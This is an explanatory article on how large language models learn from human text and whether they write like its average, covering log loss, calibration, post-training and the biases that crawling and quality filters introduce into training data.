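# Do language models write like the average of human text? Training data bias, distinctive style and effects on human language

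## How does a language model learn from human text and then write?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers make one by having a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, predict a vast quantity of text, most of it written by people, and correcting the numbers after each prediction. Whether the resulting model writes as people do on average depends on what "average" means and on which stage of its training one looks at.

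How language models learn to write matters to their users, readers and developers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use the models each week, many of them for help with their own writing, so the models' habits can spread to a great many emails and reports. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written fiction, mentions a detector that flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a feedback problem for developers, in which text that earlier models helped to write can enter the training data of later ones.

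### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model has a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands, and at every position in a text it gives each one a probability.

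Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (A real model would also leave a sliver for every other token on its list.) Once "all" is in place, the model computes a new set of probabilities for the next position, where "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

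$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

So a program that only ever predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every possible sentence, letter or novel.

Training resembles a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and learns the right answer after each guess. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program measures the error with log loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token the human author wrote. The program then adjusts the model's numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion such numbers, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

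The model learns a probability for each possible word rather than blending words together. If half the authors in some context write "sofa" and half write "couch", the model gets its best score by giving each word a probability of one half.

The text comes mainly from the web. Developers of open models rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, and add more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. They also delete duplicates, boilerplate, and pages that a filter marks as toxic or pornographic. The model therefore learns from the training distribution, which is how often words and texts occur in the data after this selection, including how those frequencies depend on context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that authors from the United States and other developed countries supply a disproportionate share of the data.

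### From base model to assistant

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a request. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity, which is a reasonable guess at how a list of exercises might continue.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which has two main steps. First, they train the model on a collection of requests, each paired with a good response. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but it is trained to predict only the tokens of the response. The second step is preference training. A person or another model compares two candidate answers to a request and marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer while lowering that of the rejected one. The chosen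 answer may still be bad. In one public collection of such pairs, the chosen answer to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie is false. Many developers also add a round of training on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, less than 1% of the pretraining amount. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse most of the OLMo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million example answers for the first step of post-training and 150,000 pairs for the second. These quantities are a poor guide to how much the style changes, since a small amount of text at the end of training can have a large effect.

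The stages are also less separate than their names suggest, since a "base model" may already have seen some assistant-style text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on their model, describes an intermediate stage of base-model training on 100 billion tokens, about 1% of which come from a collection of instructions and answers.

### Drawing one token at a time

To write, a language model has to use the probabilities it computes to choose each token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the token whose piece the dart hits comes next in the text. The model then computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the dart lands on a special token that marks the end.

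Aboulalaâ objects to the common description of a model as predicting "the next best word". The model gives a probability for every possible next word, and the operator decides how to choose among them. For example, the operator can always take the most probable word, or use the temperature setting to adjust the probabilities before drawing a word at random. If words are drawn using the unadjusted probabilities, the finished text is an exact draw from the model's probabilities over whole texts, even though the program generates only one token at a time. A word that fits 45% of such contexts then appears 45% of the time.

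### Three meanings of "the average of human writing"

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024), the writer Ted Chiang says that one way for a program to make the decisions a user leaves open is to "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". "Average" here can mean at least three things, which popular accounts tend to merge. Greyling's newsletter post *LLMs Are Average Machines*, for example, treats the most probable choice, "the centre of the distribution" and "the safe middle" as the same thing.

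The "average of human text" might mean the whole range of human writing, with every style at its real frequency. A model would produce this if it matched its training distribution and its words were sampled at random from its unadjusted probabilities. Its output would include legal briefs and angry forum posts in the same proportions as the training text. The output as a whole would be average in the way that a fair sample of a city's residents is, though no single text in it would have to be ordinary.

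"Average" might instead mean the single most probable text. That text isn't typical, although people often call it that. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates why with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over 20 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of over 53% because there are so many of them. Similarly, if a model's most likely next word has a probability of 0.45 at each step, text sampled from the model will follow the most likely word for ten steps in a row about once in 2,900 attempts. Human authors almost never write the most probable text, and programs that aim for it do badly. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that text from probability-maximising methods was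 "too probable" and had a less varied vocabulary than human text.

Finally, "average" might mean a blend of styles that no single person uses. If half of all writers use short sentences and the other half use long ones, a text with medium-length sentences would be average in this sense but unlike what either group writes.

### Telling them apart by measurement

We can find out by measuring a feature of style in many human texts and many model texts, then comparing the mean and standard deviation of each group. The mean gives the centre, and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, gives the spread. Here are invented figures for the average number of words per sentence in texts by ten human writers and in ten texts from each of three imaginary models.

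| Source | Words per sentence in ten texts | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 29, 36 | 20 | 7.7 |
| Faithful model | 10, 11, 14, 15, 18, 21, 21, 25, 30, 35 | 20 | 7.7 |
| Converging model | 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Distinctive model | 17, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 37, 44 | 28 | 7.7 |

The faithful model keeps both the mean and the spread without copying any particular writer. The converging model keeps the mean but loses the spread. Many people write sentences of about 20 words, so a reader would notice the lost spread only by comparing several of the model's texts. The distinctive model has a mean shift, so its sentence lengths vary as much as the humans' but are eight words longer on average.

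A real model can shift the average style of writing and reduce its variation at the same time. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three assistant models rewrite 300 personal stories, then placed the originals and rewrites on a combined scale of style. The rewrites from all three models were "both shifted and narrower".

To tell a midpoint from a peak, one has to check not only these two numbers but also how much human writing lies where the model's writing lies. Suppose five people write 10-word sentences and five write 30-word sentences, so that the mean is again 20. A model that always writes 20-word sentences has the right mean, but none of the people write that way. If it always writes 10-word sentences instead, its mean is off by 10 words even though half the people write like that. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes a check of this kind and reports that essays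 edited by models landed in a region of its map of meaning and style where there were no human essays. Such an empty region could still be either between human styles or beyond all of them.

The comparison must also hold the task fixed. Total variation combines differences between contexts with variation within each context, and a model could reproduce one but lose the other. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT to predict the incomes of 6,041 Americans. Given only age, race and gender, it returned nearly the same figure for people who shared those traits, and the spread grew as they supplied more detail. This is weak evidence about prose, because anyone who must give a single best guess at an income should pick something near the middle. More relevant is their finding that scientific abstracts ChatGPT wrote from a subject, a title or a summary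 were more alike than the real ones. A bell curve can be as wide as one likes with only two parameters, so a finite number of parameters doesn't make some loss of spread inevitable, contrary to what Xie and Xie argue.

Real text from different genres can test the midpoint idea. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had assistant models continue news stories and Wikipedia articles, and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm 5", a forum for simple explanations. Human news averaged 24.6 words per sentence and the human forum answers 18.6. Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, averaged 27.7 and 20.4. The gap between the genres therefore widened slightly, from 6.0 words to 7.3, when it should have closed if the model were blending all its training text into one neutral style. Within each genre, though, the generated text varied less than the human originals on most of the paper's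 measures of sentence structure.

Studies of fiction disagree about how close models' stories are to human ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. It found that the most advanced models converge on a generic story that resembles individual human stories, but that their stories as a group lack the variety of human ones. Russell and colleagues compared stories by five models with published short stories on features such as plot and the handling of time. They also found that the models' stories cluster together, but well apart from the human ones. Greyling's post wrongly presents this second study as proof that models settle at the safe centre of human storytelling. The studies may disagree partly because they used different human writers, since a model's stories could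 be close to the average forum story and far from the average published one.

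## Why should a well-trained model match its training text?

Because of how log loss is calculated, training favours the faithful model among the three imaginary ones in the table of sentence lengths, at least when it consists only of predicting human text. Log loss takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of the human text, then averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, one in a hundred adds 4.61, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite.

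### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that writers at some point in a text choose option $x$ with frequency $p(x)$, and the model gives it probability $q(x)$. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the writers' choices are. It doesn't involve $q$, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model is the extra loss that comes from having the wrong probabilities. It can't be negative, because $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$:

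$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0$$

The two sides of $\ln z \le z - 1$ are equal only at $z = 1$, so the divergence is zero only if $q(x) = p(x)$ for every option. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore uses each option exactly as often as people do.

Suppose that in a sentence about someone studying a problem, 60% of writers put "look at", 30% "examine" and 10% "delve into". Here is how five imaginary models would score, counting each phrase as a single token.

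| Model | "look at" | "examine" | "delve into" | Log loss (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.898 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.003 | 0.105 |
| Single-phrase | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| Reordered | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.118 | 0.220 |

A model's loss rises if it favours the most common phrase more than writers do. When a writer uses "look at", the sharpened model's loss is 0.29 nats lower than the matching model's, but the other 40% of the time it is 0.69 nats higher. The single-phrase model has infinite loss as soon as one person writes "examine". Even a softer version that gives 98% to "look at" and 1% to each of the others has a loss of 1.854, about twice the minimum.

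Other scores would favour typical phrases. If training counted correct guesses, always choosing "look at" would be right 60% of the time, while drawing phrases at the writers' own frequencies would be right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Exchanging $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence would give the single-phrase model a divergence of just 0.51 nats, because the exchanged formula has no term for phrases that the model never uses. With log loss, a model has to give some probability to everything people write, which is why *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls it "a coverage metric".

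Log loss penalizes a model much less for adding things that nobody writes than for leaving out things that people do write. A model that assigns 5% of its probability to nonsense at every step, and is otherwise right, loses only 0.05 nats per token, even though one in twenty of the tokens it generates would be nonsense. Such errors can also build up over a long text, since each odd token becomes part of the context for the next. So a model with a low but imperfect log loss is more likely to write some things people wouldn't than to leave out much of what they would.

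### Calibration

No real training run reaches the exact minimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that also covers models well short of it. One step in the paper's explanation of why models produce false statements is that a base model should be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often outcomes occur. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates calibration with a weather forecaster. On days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

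The argument considers one simple adjustment to a model and works out whether it would lower the loss:

1. Choose a threshold, and let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. The model gives these texts a total probability of $q(A)$, and real text falls among them with frequency $p(A)$. The miscalibration is the gap $\delta = |q(A) - p(A)|$.
2. Multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a number $s$ and leave the others alone. To make the probabilities add up to 1 again, divide them all by $Z(s) = s\,q(A) + 1 - q(A)$.
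3. The loss of the adjusted model is the old loss, minus $p(A)\ln s$, plus $\ln Z(s)$.
4. The derivative of this with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, is $q(A) - p(A)$, whose size is exactly $\delta$.

If $\delta$ isn't zero, then some $s$ slightly above or below 1 lowers the loss. If the model is flexible enough to represent this adjustment, training should already have made such an easy improvement, so little miscalibration should remain.

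The sharpened model shows the adjustment at work. With a threshold of one half, $A$ contains only "look at", to which the model gives 80% and writers 60%. The derivative is therefore 0.2, and lowering $s$ reduces the loss. The best value is $s = 0.375$, which turns 80/15/5 back into 60/30/10. (The repair is perfect only because the sharpened model kept "examine" three times as likely as "delve into".)

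In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had already proved more generally that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment from a certain family would reduce its loss by much. Neither paper's result requires that the model be able to represent the true distribution, so calibration is a much more realistic expectation than an exact match.

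The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, against how often those answers were right. The report calls the base model "highly calibrated" and says that post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human ratings, made calibration significantly worse. These plots are now mainly of historical interest. They also cover only a choice among four letters, so a model could be well calibrated on them and still write prose unlike any person's.

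Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration on answers in ordinary words. For each question they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In the one model where they could compare stages of training, Mistral 7B, a version trained only on example answers was better calibrated than one that also went through DPO, a method of preference training. This fits the theory, because training on example answers still minimises log loss and preference training does not.

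The theorem in that paper could also be used to test style, because it applies to any way of sorting answers into groups, such as by whether they use "delve" or contain a bulleted list. According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict, before answering, how often its answers will fall into each group. But Nakkiran and colleagues tested only groups based on meaning, and their base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. The most common final answer was then nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one.

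Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found post-trained Qwen3 models better calibrated than their base versions, using three methods of estimating a model's confidence. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports strong overconfidence in GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of 4,326 factual questions. Under scoring rules equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three or nine for a wrong one, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

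### From calibration to a match

A calibrated model need not reproduce its training distribution. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with no knowledge of the language passes their test if it gives every possible text the same probability. No text is then above the threshold, so both $q(A)$ and $p(A)$ are zero. The uniform model in the table would also pass a stricter test that checks every level of probability. It gives each of the three phrases a probability of one third, and when the phrases are pooled, these forecasts come true a third of the time.

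The reordered model is more worrying for a question about style. With the threshold at one half, it has no miscalibration because it gives "look at" exactly 60%, yet it writes "delve into" three times as often as people do. The stricter test would detect this error. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes how developers sometimes correct miscalibration by fitting the temperature to data with known answers, but that wouldn't fix this error. Changing the temperature makes likely options more or less dominant without changing their order, so "delve into" would remain more likely than "examine".

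Real models can also be calibrated without matching their training text. Kalai and Vempala mention trigram models, which predict each word from only the two before it. These older models are naturally calibrated for single words but mostly generate gibberish. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although the small models got fewer answers right.

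Low log loss supports the conclusion because the loss can approach the entropy only if the KL divergence approaches zero. If the divergence is $D$ nats, the model's frequency for any option or group of options differs from the true one by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality). For example, at a divergence of 0.02 nats, no phrase's frequency is off by more than 10 percentage points.

The guarantee is weaker for whole texts. A text's log loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so minimising one minimises the other, but small divergences also add up. At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then guarantees nothing. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a less strict measure, the share of real texts to which the model gives less than some small fraction of their true probability. It proves that next-token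 prediction can make this share small without the same dependence on length. In its experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while this share stayed level. Graph reasoning is very different from prose, and the main theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution. Still, the result is a reason to expect that a base model keeps most of the range of its training text even when its probabilities for long texts are inexact.

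It is hard to say how close real models come to the minimum. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tracked how the loss falls as models grow. For images and video, it fell towards a floor, which they interpret as the entropy of the data, with the remaining loss above it as the KL divergence. On photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, models with billions of parameters came within a few nats per image of that floor. They found no floor for language. On their fitted curve, the loss falls by about 15% with each tenfold increase in model size, and they could not yet estimate the entropy of natural language from it.

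Models have grown a great deal since then, but nobody can calculate the divergence from a model's loss alone. As Chen and colleagues explain, the calculation requires the true probability of each text, which is unknown. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, its developers can't tell from that figure how much is due to human unpredictability and how much to the model's error.

### Enough data and a capable enough model

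An exact match needs more than the right training objective. Henighan and colleagues assume unlimited data, and then unlimited model size and computing power. Kalai and colleagues say that a perfect match would take "prohibitively large training data".

Rare expressions show why a model shouldn't simply copy the frequencies in its training text. Suppose one writer in 10,000 uses a certain phrase in some context, and the training data contain that context 5,000 times. The phrase has a 61% chance of never appearing there. A model that copied the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero, and the model's divergence from the real distribution would be infinite. Neural networks avoid this by giving every token at least a little probability and by generalising from similar contexts, but the frequency they give to a rare phrase is then partly a guess. A model that could only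 repeat its training documents would also fail, because it would give every new text a probability of zero.

How closely a model matches its training text also depends on its capacity. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the avoidable loss into two terms, one that shrinks as the model gains parameters and another that shrinks as it sees more data. Extra data therefore barely helps when the loss comes mostly from having too few parameters, and vice versa.

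A model that is too limited can blend its predictions for different contexts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the previous two words, "out of", which are the same in both cases. If the sentences are equally common, it minimizes its loss by giving each ending a probability of 50%. These probabilities are calibrated and correct as an average over the two sentences, but wrong for each of them. A model that uses more of the preceding text can distinguish the sentences, which lowers its log loss.

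### A prompt selects part of human writing

The loss is an average over all the contexts $c$ in the training data, each weighted by how often it occurs, $\mu(c)$:

$$\text{log loss} = \sum_c \mu(c)\,\Big[\,\text{entropy of } p(\cdot \mid c) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

A model that minimises log loss matches what people write in each context, which is much harder than matching the overall frequencies. Suppose that half the sentences in the three-phrase example come from academic articles, which use "look at" 30% of the time, "examine" 50% and "delve into" 20%. The other half come from forum posts, where the shares are 90%, 10% and 0%. Together they give the 60/30/10 split in the example. A model that used those overall frequencies everywhere would have a loss of 0.898, while one that recognised the source and adapted to it would have a loss of 0.677.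 A model therefore has a higher loss if it writes in the average style of all human text when the context shows which kind of text it is. This would lead us to expect the gap that Ju and colleagues found between generated news and generated forum answers, although the models they tested were assistants.

A prompt is also a context, so a model that matches its training text continues a prompt the way similar passages in that text continue. Given the opening of a court judgment, it continues in the style of a judgment, without mixing in the style of recipes or forum arguments, and its continuations vary as real judgments do.

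If the prompt leaves the source open, the first few words the model draws can determine it. In the example, "delve into" means the text is academic, since no forum author uses the phrase, while "look at" makes a forum post 75% likely. A matching model continues the text according to these probabilities. Each finished text reads like one source or the other, and the average frequencies appear only across many texts.

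People also don't ask models for each kind of text in the proportion it appears in the training data. If someone asks only for cover letters, the sameness of the results may reflect the genre more than the model.

Because the loss weights each context by $\mu(c)$, a model can be badly wrong in rare contexts and barely increase its loss. A divergence of 5 nats in contexts that make up a millionth of the data adds only 0.000005 nats. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training text among the causes of errors, such as the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. A context that never occurs in the data has zero weight, so minimising log loss doesn't directly constrain what the model writes there.

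## Does the training text represent human writing?

A model that reproduced its training distribution exactly would differ from human writing in every way that distribution does. Some differences arise before developers collect any text, because people publish only a small part of what they write. Text messages, office emails and school exercises mostly stay private, and speech becomes text only if someone transcribes it. Developers then copy some of the public text, delete most of what they copy and change the proportions of the rest.

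Few companies publish details of how they filter their training text. *Olmo 3* gives an unusually complete account. It reports how many documents remained after each filtering step, and its developers also released the training text.

### What reaches the web and the crawl

An active minority of users writes most of the web, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Much of the text also comes from organisations. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page and classified three-quarters of them as belonging to organisations.

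Common Crawl doesn't include pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. It also obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to block crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) sampled working Slovak websites from the domain registry and found that a list derived from Common Crawl included 2,010 of them and missed 5,777. Of the listed sites, 2.94% opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of the missing ones. That difference is small compared with the share of sites missing, about three-quarters, though those sites may contain much less than three-quarters of the text.

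The crawl doesn't seem to favor better pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) examined 5.65 million hosts in one 2024 crawl and found a correlation of −0.08 between how fully Common Crawl had covered each host and how much of the host's text an automatic scorer rated highly. The paper estimates that the crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it already had, assuming that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. This is mildly good news for anyone who wants a representative sample, because the crawl's gaps are at least not related to the quality scores, but the later steps are much more selective.

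Web training text comes unevenly from different countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus that Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to where an author lives, since a Lagos newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. But Lucy and colleagues used the places that site owners mentioned when describing themselves, and also found that most of their websites belonged to the United States and the United Kingdom.

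### From 253 billion documents to 3 billion

The OLMo 3 developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which run to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. Their software removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long documents, and documents with too many symbols or too much internal repetition. A language classifier then kept only English documents. These filters removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

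For this model, then, "human writing" means English writing. The classifier also removes some English text, because it scores how English a page looks and developers choose the cut-off. C4 required a probability of 0.99, while FineWeb, a newer corpus of 15 trillion tokens, required 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Lucy and colleagues ran four language classifiers and six quality filters over their websites. They found that the classifiers can reject English text from countries where English isn't the main language, because the classifiers treat each page as having only one language. Online shops also got low scores, since a list of product names doesn't look much like English.

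Simple rules about length, symbols and common words also remove more pages from some groups of sites than from others. One such set, which DeepMind first used for its Gopher model, removed 31% of pages from East Asian sites and 26% from Northern European ones. The rates differed much more by subject and occupation. The rules removed 47% of pages from a group of sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers but 16% of those by counsellors.

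*propella-1* (2026) compared six languages in FineWeb-2 and found substantially different mixtures of content, with some of the largest differences in how commercial the text was. FineWeb-2 applies the same processing steps to text in many languages from one crawl, so the paper attributes the differences to what people publish in each language. Within English, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audited six common corpora and describes a structural bias towards American English.

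Next, deleting exact copies cut OLMo 3's web text from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recur across documents, such as page headers. These passages made up 14% of the remaining text. A press release that 500 sites had copied now counts once, the same as a blog post that nobody copied. This makes the corpus a better sample of what people have written, but it reflects less well how often they come across each text.

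The developers later put repeated copies back in, but only of documents with high quality scores. The final mix contains 3.15 billion different web documents, about one for every 80 at the start. Much of what they removed was duplicates, spam and text in other languages, so the proportion of distinct English writing lost was smaller than that ratio implies. They used about a third of the 9.7 billion documents left after duplicates were removed.

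### Which writers the filters remove

C4's list of banned words is the first well-documented case of a filter with a social bias. C4's makers deleted every document that contained a word on this list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into groups by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The researchers also estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

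Filters that score "quality" came next. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from random web pages, then favoured web pages that resembled the reference texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest with the others held constant. Scores were one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points larger. Together, the school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

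The same study found larger effects of style and subject. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. A corpus chosen by these scores therefore leans towards long, impersonal articles about public affairs. The scores were no higher for reliable news sites than for unreliable ones.

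Those two filters are no longer current, but newer ones can have stronger effects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of dialect model as Dodge and colleagues to search 12 corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Some of their counts are below.

| Corpus | Filtering | Share of documents in African American Language |
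|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | light | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | rules and word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | rules | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | rules and an "educational" scorer | 0.0009% |

The word list lowered this variety's share of C4 by about a third. The educational scorer, which turns FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu, lowered the variety's share to about a thirtieth of what it was. Even without the word list, only about one C4 document in 900 was in this variety, so what people post on the open web matters at least as much as the filter.

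The dialect model also makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample of documents from C4. Where the model's confidence was at least 90%, the annotators recognised features of the variety only 23% of the time. Many of the other documents were lists of rappers' names or search terms, which an educational scorer would reject in any dialect. Of the texts that did have the features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies. A language model trained on this material would get few examples of the variety and learn a distorted version of it.

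Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so a formal reference text doesn't always bias a filter against dialect.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, an assistant model, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, aiming to keep the information the same. Three scorers then rated the educational value of both versions from 0 to 5. The average score from FineWeb-Edu rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by about 0.4. Between 5% and 7% of the documents scored below the usual cut-off of 3 before rewriting and reached it afterwards.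 The averages rose in all 26 subject areas. Rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, so the rise may not be entirely due to bias.

OLMo 3's quality scorer uses a different standard of good writing. Its positive examples come from the "Explain Like I'm 5" forum and from three collections of requests and answers, OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat, in which chatbots wrote most of the answers. Its negative examples are ordinary web pages. The developers rank documents within each of 24 topics, drop the lowest-scoring ones and repeat the best up to seven times. Ranking within topics prevents the scorer from replacing pages about fashion with pages about law, but among pages about fashion, one that reads like a chatbot's answer will tend to get more copies than one that doesn't. The style of assistants can therefore enter a base model even when people wrote every page.

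Larger models may need less filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on filtered and unfiltered versions of a pool of about 670 million tokens. The loss curves for filtered and unfiltered text crossed earlier in larger models, which suggests that a large enough model can do without some of the filters. By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that for German, several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered one. Both sets of experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs, so I wouldn't assume that filters will disappear soon.

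### The weights given to sources

Developers also decide how much text from each source to use. The OLMo 3 developers had 9.3 trillion tokens of cleaned text and trained on 5.9 trillion, with the sources in different proportions than in the cleaned text.

| Source | Share of cleaned text | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
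| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with mathematical markup | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

To choose the proportions, they trained many models with only 30 million parameters on different mixtures and measured each one's loss on a set of test tasks. They then predicted which mixture would give the lowest average loss. The chosen mixture has far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. They chose it to improve results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, not to reflect what people write.

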